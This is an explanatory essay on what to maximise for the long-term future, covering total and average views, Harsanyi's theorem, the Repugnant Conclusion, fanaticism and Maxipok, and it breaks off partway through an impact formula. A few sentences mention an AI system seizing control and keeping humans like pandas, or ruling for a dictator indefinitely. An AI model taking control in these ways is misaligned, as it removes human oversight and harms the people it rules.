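# What to maximise for the long-term future, and how humanity could choose between competing objectives

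## The question and the concepts it uses

Some choices have effects that last for centuries, such as how much carbon to leave in the air, which institutions to entrench, and how much risk of human extinction to accept. Philosophers and economists who study such choices face two questions. The first is what should count as success. A future might be good because its inhabitants are happy, because there are a great many of them, because nobody in it suffers terribly, or because it contains knowledge and wild nature as well as happy people. The second is how humanity should decide what to do when people disagree about the first. A person can have a firm answer to either question and none to the other. For example, a convinced utilitarian may not know whether utilitarians should get their way when they are outnumbered.

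The question about success belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than which. Axiology is narrower than ethics as a whole because it does not cover what anyone ought to do. But Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that even people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results need a view about which results are good.

### Objective functions

An objective function is a rule that takes a description of a possible future and returns a number, with higher numbers for better futures. Maximising it means choosing the available option with the highest number. For example, we could describe two very small futures by scoring each person's wellbeing, meaning how good the life is for that person. Future A contains three people, at levels 9, 9 and 3. Future B contains five people, all at level 5.

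| Objective | Future A | Future B | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 21 | 25 | B |
| Average wellbeing | 7 | 5 | A |
| Wellbeing of the worst-off person | 3 | 5 | B |

People can agree on every fact about both futures and still disagree about which is better. The total and the level of the worst-off person can also favour different futures. If one person in B loses three units and the other four each gain one, the levels become 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2. B still has the higher total, at 26, but A now wins on the other two measures.

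Total and average wellbeing rank A and B differently only because the two futures contain different numbers of people. Greaves writes the total as |X| × X̄, where |X| is the number of people in a future and X̄ is their average wellbeing, and the average as X̄ alone. When |X| is the same in both futures, the two formulas give the same ranking. Choices with effects over centuries usually change how many people will ever live, so they fall under population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Deciding to add up wellbeing for a fixed group does not settle how to compare those outcomes.

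The scores in the table also depend on comparisons between people. To add them up, one must be able to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and to find the worst-off person, one must be able to compare how well off different people are. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, a survey of the formal theory, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) describe a preparatory stage in which the evaluator picks comparable scales for everyone. They concede that thoroughly rational evaluators can disagree completely at this stage, for instance about how quickly extra income stops improving a life. Evaluators have to make these value judgements themselves, because the mathematics shows only which judgements are compatible with each other.

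### Welfarism

All three objectives in the table look only at wellbeing. Welfarism is the view that they are right to do so, because the value of an outcome depends only on the wellbeing of those in it. The economist Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, writes it as

W = w(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

where W is the value of the outcome, uᵢ is the utility of individual i, and w can be any function at all. Utilitarianism adds that w is a plain sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. A utilitarian is therefore always a welfarist, but a welfarist can reject the sum and give extra weight to the badly off, or care about the average.

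Ng argues for welfarism by imagining two worlds. He says that nothing matters morally in a world that never contains a conscious being. He thinks the same is true of a world whose inhabitants can perceive things but can never feel pleasure or pain. If something mattered apart from its effects on feelings, it should matter in that second world too, so he concludes that only effects on feelings matter. This last step is doubtful, because sentience might be necessary for anything to matter without being the only thing that matters. For example, keeping a promise could be pointless among beings who feel nothing, but worth more than the happiness it produces among beings who do feel.

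Taken literally, Ng's formula expresses a stricter doctrine, formal welfarism, on which the list of welfare levels alone determines how good an outcome is. A looser welfarist can also consider what kinds of wellbeing people have. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, draws a similar distinction between "pure" and "impure" versions. An impure welfarist may say that pleasure in another's misfortune adds nothing to the value of the world, or that it is better when good people flourish than when wicked people do. Bramble also counts a concern for equality as impure, but formal welfarism can include such a concern, because a rule that ranks futures by their worst-off member uses only the list of levels.

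Formal welfarism follows from conditions that many people would accept one at a time. D'Aspremont and Gevers present the result for a rule that ranks at least three outcomes. The rule must be able to rank them however well or badly each person fares in each. Two outcomes must tie whenever every person does equally well in both. The ranking of any two outcomes must depend only on how people fare in those two, not on any other outcomes. A rule that meets these conditions can use only the list of individual scores. Someone who thinks that two worlds with the same people, equally well off, could differ in value because only one has a rainforest must reject the condition about ties.

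### What wellbeing is

The discussion so far leaves open what the scores measure. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings. It divides theories of wellbeing into the usual three families. According to hedonism, wellbeing consists of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. According to desire theories, it consists of getting what one wants, even if one never finds out. According to objective list theories, several things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and happiness, are good for a person whatever that person's attitude to them.

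The choice affects what goes into the function. Ng, who is a hedonist, gives several reasons why people's preferences and their happiness diverge. People make mistakes, keep watching television when they know they would be better off getting up, and care about others. A soldier who volunteers for a fatal mission gets what he prefers but loses a life he expected to enjoy. Ng objects that a sum of preferences counts a person's welfare directly and then again through the preferences of those who care about them. Suppose the first of two people has preferences u₁ = w₁ + ½w₂, where w stands for happiness, and the second cares only about herself, so that u₂ = w₂. The sum of preferences is then w₁ + 1½w₂, which gives the altruist's own happiness less weight than the egoist's. A desire theorist can avoid this by counting only people's desires about their own lives, but then has to say which desires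 those are.

### Conditions on an objective

Theorists often argue about conditions that a good objective function should meet, rather than about whole functions. The conditions that matter most here appear in *The Saturation View* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term future.

Under the Pareto principle, when two worlds contain the same people, one is better if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Even this modest requirement rules out the worst-off rule from the table, which treats (3, 5) and (3, 9) as equally good although the second person is much better off in (3, 9). The usual fix is leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if they tie, and so on.

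Under Anonymity, it makes no difference who holds which level, so (9, 3) and (3, 9) are equally good. Applied across time, it rules out counting a person for less because she will be born later. Ng notes that John Harsanyi's 1955 derivation of utilitarianism yields only a weighted sum of utilities, which could count some people for more than others, and that adding Anonymity makes the weights equal.

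Separability is the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence how its outcomes are compared. Suppose we could create one more person at wellbeing level 5. The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, so this adds 5 whatever else has happened in history. The average view ranks them by average wellbeing, so the addition makes the world better if everyone else who ever lives averages 4, and worse if they average 6. On that view, deciding whether to have a child would require knowing how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or how many aliens there are. Many philosophers consider this a serious objection to the average view. But not everyone accepts separability, and anyone who values variety will want to consider what already exists when judging what to add.

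Choices about the far future are also gambles. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A 50% chance of a future worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50, so it beats a guaranteed 40. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth a billion beats a guaranteed 999, which is much harder to accept.

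Probabilities of this kind describe uncertainty about what will happen. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, and it can remain when every fact is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a woman who can either conceive now and have a child whose life will be hard but worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better life. Even if she knows all of this for certain, she may still wonder whether waiting is better, since waiting would not make the first child better off. Averaging over moral theories, as one averages over outcomes, requires a common unit, and a theory about rights may not assign quantities of value at all.

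### Why the choice matters more as power grows

These disputes matter in practice even though people with very different outlooks want many of the same things. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains, health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist and a preference theorist will both pay to cure a disease, although neither regards health as good in itself. They agree about means, and that agreement lasts only as long as people lack better means.

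A civilisation that had cured its diseases and ended poverty would have to decide what is worth pursuing for its own sake. With enough control over minds and matter, the hedonist's ideal might become an undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any meaningful preferences left. The preference theorist's ideal might be full of people completing difficult projects that they care about intensely and only sometimes enjoy. Each would think the other's world had lost most of the value it could have had. Forethought compares people who agree today to two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot, in any direction. They are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought expects people's views to diverge further as they redesign their own natures and consult AI advisers trained in different ways.

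Some of today's agreement may not be sincere either, since people who voice unusual moral views face social penalties. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People who share a moral theory might still disagree about what to maximise. Two classical utilitarians, who both think the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness, would also have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters" and doubts that people who start from different intuitions would set them all the same way.

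How much this matters depends on whether only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Forethought argues that this is so, but the claim is open to challenge. If a world in which everyone lives well is already most of the way to the best on both theories, the hedonist and the preference theorist can both accept it and lose little. Nobody can test this yet, because no civilisation has run out of diseases to cure. The argument does show that agreement about near-term goals, such as building a hospital, is weak evidence of agreement about the next million years.

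### Facts, values and authority

Disagreements about the future can be about facts or values. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, in which case better evidence could in principle settle the matter. Forethought thinks that a good deal of apparent moral disagreement is like this. The dispute between the hedonist and the preference theorist is about values, so such evidence would not settle it.

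Two people who share every factual belief and the same objective function can still disagree about authority, such as whether one generation may bind the next, or whether a minority that happens to be right may overrule a majority. D'Aspremont and Gevers insist on separating political decisions from judgements about how good an outcome is. A political procedure has to accept people's preferences as they are and account for voters who misreport them for advantage. A private citizen judging outcomes can set aside preferences that seem ill-informed and consider the consequences directly. A person can therefore coherently approve of a voting procedure while objecting morally to a law it produced. One reason they give is that procedures outlast ordinary legislation. The question of authority is even harder for decisions about the distant future, because most of the people affected do not yet exist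 and cannot vote.

Some proposals for the long-term future name an objective, such as total wellbeing, the avoidance of existential catastrophe, variety, less suffering, goods other than wellbeing, or the discounted welfare and sustainability targets of climate economists. Others name a procedure for deciding. Humanity might postpone the choice until it has reflected, treat it as a vote or bargain between moral theories, divide resources between groups with different values, or appoint someone to speak for people not yet born.

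## Maximising total wellbeing

On the total view, a happy life counts the same whether someone lives it now or in a million years. If humanity survives and spreads beyond Earth, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Together, their lives matter far more on this view than those of the eight billion or so people alive today.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to calculate how much humanity loses by waiting to settle space. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimates that machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

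10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. Some people doubt that a simulated mind would be conscious, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans only, with ten billion around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom thinks this is an argument for safety, though it seems to be one for developing technology as fast as possible. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to delay settlement by more than decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that settlement never happens. A utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay in return for a small gain in safety. Bostrom shortens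 this to "Minimize existential risk!", which closely resembles Maxipok, a rule he had proposed in 2002.

The ranking of safety over speed depends on counting people who might never exist. Suppose we care only about people who are alive or will exist anyway. Extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from about six billion people, a loss Bostrom compares to the toll of poverty and disease. He adds that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, if medicine can stop ageing, and he thinks putting the chance below 1% would be overconfident. Those people have a reason to want technology soon, since they wouldn't benefit from a settlement that began after they died of old age. They would have to trade speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

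Bostrom's argument, which does not assume that wellbeing is pleasure, works on any view in which a large part of what is good keeps growing with the number of people. It works less well if variety is most of what matters, since the total view allows filling the galaxies with copies of one extremely happy life.

### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply this reasoning to how we should spend money today. They argue that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins about a century from now, and "good" means expected good, given what we know. The latest version of the paper is a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

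In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill take their population scenarios from Toby Newberry. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century, there are 10¹⁴ people still to come. Settling the Solar System raises the number to 10²⁷, settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds to 10⁴⁵. These numbers are so far apart that the expected population depends almost entirely on the largest scenario one takes seriously. For example, a 0.01% chance of 10³⁶ lives adds 10³² expected lives. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and think the true expectation is higher. They also try 10¹⁸, and 10¹⁴ for readers who rule out both space settlement and digital minds.

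They compare spending on the far future with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For each population estimate, the table gives the expected number of lives, or the equivalent, that $100 adds or saves.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
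| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, and it is also the row with the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert judgement. They then assume that a billion well-spent dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The 1% is a guess, and they admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. For anyone who distrusts this guess, the argument works only if they give some weight to space settlement or digital minds.

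Greaves and MacAskill respond to the objection that the effects of our actions fade over time. They argue that some states of the world last for an extremely long time once the world enters them, so if we can change the chance of entering such a state, the effect does not fade. Extinction is the clearest case, and a dictatorship that hands power to an immortal AI system might be another. The argument requires that we not discount future wellbeing merely because it is in the future, and they concede that even a modest discount rate would defeat it. It is also narrower than the name "strong longtermism" suggests. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

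### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why we should add wellbeing up in the first place. The economist John Harsanyi gave the main formal argument in 1955. His theorem is about a fixed group of people and about prospects, which are gambles over outcomes. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. We can then give each person i a utility function uᵢ such that she prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility.
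- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good overall. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.

It follows that the overall value of an outcome, up to a choice of zero point, is

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where the weights aᵢ are positive. Anonymity then makes the weights equal, provided that we can compare people's utilities.

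An example with two people shows how the premises lead to a sum. Suppose outcome X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, outcome Y gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and outcome Z gives each of them 5. If we toss a fair coin to choose between X and Y, each has an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The third premise then implies that the toss and Z are equally good overall. The second implies that the value of the toss is the average of the values of X and Y, so Z must have that value too. If we treat Ann and Bob alike, X and Y have the same value, so all three outcomes are equally good.

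An egalitarian will want to rank Z higher. She could, for instance, score outcomes by adding the square roots of people's utilities, which gives about 3.2 for X and Y and 4.5 for Z. But then she must prefer Z to the coin toss, although neither Ann nor Bob prefers it. She can avoid this only by dropping a premise, and Peter Diamond argued in 1967 for dropping the second. If only one of them can have the 10, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to Ann, yet Harsanyi's premises imply that the two are equally good.

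Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's preferences between gambles and may not track amounts of wellbeing. Suppose Ann and Bob are both cautious, each indifferent between 25 units of wellbeing for certain and a coin toss between 100 and nothing. We can represent this by taking utility to be the square root of wellbeing, so that the certain option has a utility of 5, halfway between the coin toss's possible utilities of 10 and 0. Outcome X then contains 100 units of wellbeing and Z contains 50. Harsanyi's formula still ranks them equally, but the total view ranks X far higher. So someone who gives extra weight to the badly off can accept the whole theorem and still reject the total view.

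Harsanyi's defenders can reply that there is no separate scale of wellbeing, and that "twice as great a benefit" is defined by how a rational person would trade it against risk. This may be right, but it is a further claim about wellbeing that the theorem does not prove. The theorem also leaves open whether creating more people is good, because it assumes a fixed population. Harsanyi favoured maximising average wellbeing when the size of the population could vary.

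### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His Mere Addition Paradox leads to much the same conclusion without assuming the total view, so rejecting that view may not be enough to avoid it.

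World A has ten billion people at wellbeing level 100. World A+ has the same people at the same level, plus ten billion others at level 30. The extra people are glad to be alive and their existence harms nobody, so A+ does not seem worse than A. In world B, all twenty billion people are at level 70. B has a higher total than A+ (1,400 billion against 1,300 billion), a higher average (70 against 65) and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, it seems B must be better than A.

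We can now do the same to B. Each round doubles the population and multiplies the wellbeing level by 0.7. After thirteen rounds there are about 82 trillion people at a level just below 1, and each round looked like an improvement.

One way to resist this argument is to say that A and A+ are not comparable, in which case A+ can be "no worse" than A without being at least as good. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* responds with the Benign Addition Proof, in which the original people also gain a little from the addition, for example by moving from a wellbeing of 100 to 101. It is hard to deny that this makes the world better, since everyone who was already there benefits and the newcomers have lives worth living. Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks our intuition against it is unreliable, partly because people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that theories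 designed to avoid it have worse implications.

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems which show that the problem is not specific to Parfit's worlds. In one of the strongest, he shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of these conditions, stated here informally:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
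- **Non-extreme priority.** A very large gain for enough people can outweigh a slight loss for one person.
- **Non-elitism.** Making one person slightly worse off can be worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
- **Weak non-sadism.** There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with good lives, however many.
- **Weak quality addition.** Adding some group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

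The total view violates the last condition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh both the terrible lives and the lost excellent ones. Other theories violate other conditions. The proof assumes that "better than" is transitive, and that one can get from a very good life to a barely good one in small steps. Some philosophers reject one of these assumptions rather than a condition. But if both assumptions hold, no formula can satisfy every condition on the list. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, likewise stress that formal arguments have shown that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without accepting some other drawback.

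In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, agreeing that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (Spears, 2021) explains that they had different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some think it is one consideration among many, and others think it makes no sense. Critics on an online forum complained that the statement offers little new argument and relies on the standing of its signatories. That seems fair, since 29 signatures are not a reason to accept the conclusion. But the statement is useful evidence that accepting the conclusion is now a respectable position in the field, which was much less true when Parfit named it.

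### Rival views and their costs

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because people with barely good lives lower the average. But it has a worse problem when lives are bad. If everyone in the world lives in agony at a wellbeing level of −100, adding people at −90 raises the average. The average view therefore implies that we would improve this world by creating more people in agony, as long as their agony was slightly less severe.

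Critical-level views also add up wellbeing, but first subtract a fixed amount c from each person's. If c is 10, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above 10. Adding barely good lives therefore makes the world worse, and enough of them can make it worse than a world where everyone's life is terrible. For example, 1,000 people at −100 score −110,000, while 30,000 people at 5, all glad to be alive, score −150,000. Arrhenius calls this implication the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

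On person-affecting views, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, but the people who never come into existence lose nothing. These views face the non-identity problem. Suppose that burning all the cheap fossil fuel leaves people in the year 2300 at a wellbeing level of 20 instead of 80. The policy would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so entirely different people would be alive in 2300. None of them would be worse off because of the policy, since without it they would not have existed. On a narrow person-affecting view, the policy has therefore not made 2300 any worse. Wider versions match each person in one future with a counterpart in the other and compare their wellbeing. These versions can imply that the policy is bad, but they usually still imply that extinction is bad only because of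 what it does to people already alive.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not depend on everyone agreeing about extinction. If a dictator's AI system might rule a vast population for millions of years, making its rule less cruel is good on the total view, the average view and the wider person-affecting views, and even for someone who thinks human survival is bad on balance.

### Large background populations

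The average view also seems to make human survival much less important, since doubling the number of future people does not double the average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how many people and animals exist regardless of what we do.

Suppose this background population is a million, with an average wellbeing of 4. Adding ten people at level 9 raises the average by 50/1,000,010. Adding twenty raises it by 100/1,000,020, almost exactly twice as much. Each newcomer adds roughly (9 − 4) divided by a million, so the average view ranks these additions as a critical-level view with c = 4 would. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and a critical-level view with c equal to the background average agree more closely as the background population grows. They prove similar results for views that give extra people diminishing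 value. Several egalitarian views also end up behaving like a sum that gives more weight to gains for the badly off.

The real background population may be large enough for this to matter. By a conservative estimate, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived and died since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If humanity keeps its present size until Earth becomes uninhabitable, it will add only about 10¹⁷ people. Tarsney and Thomas work through an example in which average wellbeing is 1 for the present generation, 2 for future people and 0 for the background population, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. With no background population, the average view supports lowering the present generation's average wellbeing by two billionths of a unit to reduce that risk by one in a billion. With a background of 10¹³, roughly the number of past mammals weighted by lifespan and neuron count, it supports giving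 up four millionths. With 10²⁰, it supports giving up 0.02, or 2% of the present generation's wellbeing, which is the same as the matching critical-level view supports.

This surprising result makes the case for preventing extinction less dependent on the total view. But it does not always favour survival. If the universe is full of alien civilisations happier than our descendants would be, human survival is a loss on the average view. The result also does not apply to person-affecting views, since Tarsney and Thomas only consider theories on which people's identities make no difference.

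Someone who holds the average view could try to exclude the background by averaging only over people whom present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people at different times would then average over different groups, so two people who hold the same theory and know all the same facts could work against each other and produce an outcome that both consider worse. The average view also loses one of its main attractions when the background is large. If the background average is zero, adding enough barely good lives is better than adding a smaller group of excellent ones, which is close to the conclusion the view was meant to avoid.

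### Tiny probabilities and infinite worlds

Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

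The gamble is surprisingly hard to reject in a principled way. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a sequence of bets that starts with a guaranteed benefit, where each later bet offers a far larger prize but a slightly lower chance of winning. If each step cuts the chance by 1%, it falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble. To avoid that, she has to refuse some step, turning down an enormous increase in the prize because of a tiny decrease in the chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases.

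Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities in their own case are not that small. On their figures, spending a billion dollars on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against risks of 1 in a million. For a $10,000 donation, the chance falls to 1 in 10 billion, and they admit that the comparison with everyday precautions is then weak.

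Even the figure for society covers only the chance of averting a catastrophe, and the enormous payoff also depends on the future turning out to be enormous. One way to reach their estimate of 10¹⁸ lives is to assign a one-in-a-billion probability to humanity filling the Solar System. Combined with the 1 in 100,000, that makes a chance of one in a hundred trillion. Someone who thinks humanity is fairly likely to settle the Solar System can avoid relying on such a small probability, but someone who finds that barely credible is accepting a fanatical gamble, even if she describes it as a sensible precaution.

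Total wellbeing is also hard to compare if the universe is infinite. If there are infinitely many happy people, the total is already infinite and adding a billion more does not change it. If there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people, the total may not be defined at all. Bostrom sets aside the possibility of an infinite universe in a footnote, but Tarsney and Thomas regard it as very real.

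Pareto and Anonymity can also conflict, so the problem is not only one of arithmetic. Imagine a person for every whole number, positive and negative. In the first world, everyone numbered 1 or higher is at level 1, and everyone else is at 0. The second world is the same except that person 0 is also at level 1. It is better for her and worse for no one, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But if we give each person in the first world the level of the person one number above, we get exactly the second world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. We therefore have to restrict one of the principles.

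Tarsney and Thomas suggest a partial solution. If two infinite worlds differ only in a finite part, we can ignore what they have in common and add up the rest. This would work for most ordinary comparisons, but not for choices that affect infinitely many people.

In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson also focus on the parts of an infinite universe that we can affect. The essay *Eternal Futures and Finite Agency* objects that this makes no sense if the future already exists in the same way as the present. The objection is unconvincing, because a future that exists in that way can still depend on what we do now.

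### From better to ought

Even if the total view is right about which futures are better, we may not be obliged to bring about the best one. Most people think there are constraints, such as not killing one person to save five, and prerogatives, such as being free to spend some of your money on yourself. Greaves and MacAskill respond with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They say that the most important decisions facing us today meet these conditions, so we ought to choose near-best options, which by their earlier argument are the ones that are near-best for the far future.

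The first premise is modest, since most of us think that people can be required to give up luxuries and accept danger in wartime. The argument applies only where no serious moral constraint would be violated, so it does not justify atrocities for the sake of the future. Greaves and MacAskill deny that strong longtermism would justify the guillotine, even if the French Revolution had good results in the long run.

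In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the general principle that constraints and prerogatives become insignificant whenever enough value is at stake. He also argues that the non-identity problem undermines the inference from "this would be better" to "we ought to do it" for the kinds of improvement Greaves and MacAskill have in mind. As Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill hoped to avoid disputes about whether adding happy people is good by pointing to ways of making a large future population better off. But those interventions also change who will exist. In a war or a famine, high stakes plausibly override my prerogatives because particular people will suffer or die if I do nothing. If I do nothing about the far future, the people who live then may have worse lives than other people would have had if I had acted, but I have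 not made any of them worse off.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse governments from acting on climate change, since most of its victims are not yet born and climate policy affects who they will be. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we owe such people nothing. But strong longtermism also requires that our reasons to benefit them outweigh our reasons to help people who are dying now, and the climate example does not show this.

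The other objection is to adding up benefits across people at all. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. It makes sense for me to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because I get the benefit. But when one person suffers so that others can gain, the person who suffers gets none of the benefit. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We could free him at once by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks we should, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to the technician's.

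Heikkinen (2022) argues in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* that views like Scanlon's conflict with strong longtermism. The conflict is sharpest if we compare people's prospects before we know how things will turn out. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety improves each future person's prospects by about one part in a trillion, while a bednet can make a real difference to a particular child's chance of survival. If we can only weigh claims of comparable strength against each other, the child's claim takes priority however many future people there are.

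Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would also excuse people from voting, cutting their emissions or fighting in the Second World War, since each of these acts makes only a tiny difference to any other individual's prospects. They concede that nobody in their examples passes up the chance to save many identified people, but a donor who chooses the far future over a malaria charity may do so. To show that the donor ought to choose the far future, they would have to argue directly that enough tiny improvements in people's prospects can outweigh a child's life.

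## Preventing existential catastrophe or improving the futures that survive

People who reject the total view can still agree with its supporters that humanity should survive. Both groups can follow Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe either ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces its potential for desirable development, so humans could live through one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the examples of a totalitarian regime that never falls and an AI system that takes control and keeps some humans alive much as we keep giant pandas.

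Preventing existential catastrophe is an attractive goal because people can pursue it without agreeing on what the best future is. A hedonist and a preference theorist can work together on preventing pandemics and leave their dispute to people who have had longer to think about it. But the definition of existential catastrophe includes the word "desirable", so they can agree on whether humanity is extinct and still disagree on whether a surviving future is a catastrophe. A galaxy full of undifferentiated bliss might be close to ideal for the hedonist and an existential catastrophe for the preference theorist. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness may not even want to prevent extinction.

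### Public judgements about extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they tend to rank preventing it below several other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the US and China. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. Of 185 Americans asked about extinction in isolation, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

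Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment of Parfit's to test whether people consider extinction uniquely bad. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter implies that extinction is uniquely bad, because the last 20% of deaths add more badness than the first 80%.

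Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the share in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

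Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. The zebra result and the British sterilisation result fit this explanation, but the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the US sample. Of 28 participants who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad on the original question.

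The experiments are evidence that people's view of extinction depends on how good they expect the future to be. They are weaker evidence that anyone who thinks carefully will put survival first, which is roughly what Schubert and colleagues suggest, because the reminder mentioned only the long future that extinction would prevent. Nobody read a version in which that future was long and miserable. Maxipok leaves out differences in quality among OK outcomes.

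### Survival and quality in one formula

MacAskill and Assadi put both considerations into a single formula. The impact of an action x is

impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- **Px** is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x.
- **Pb** is the same probability under a baseline action b, in which we simply waste the time or money.
- **Kx** is the expected value of the future if we do x and no existential catastrophe happens.
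- **Kb** is the expected value of the future under the baseline if no existential catastrophe happens.

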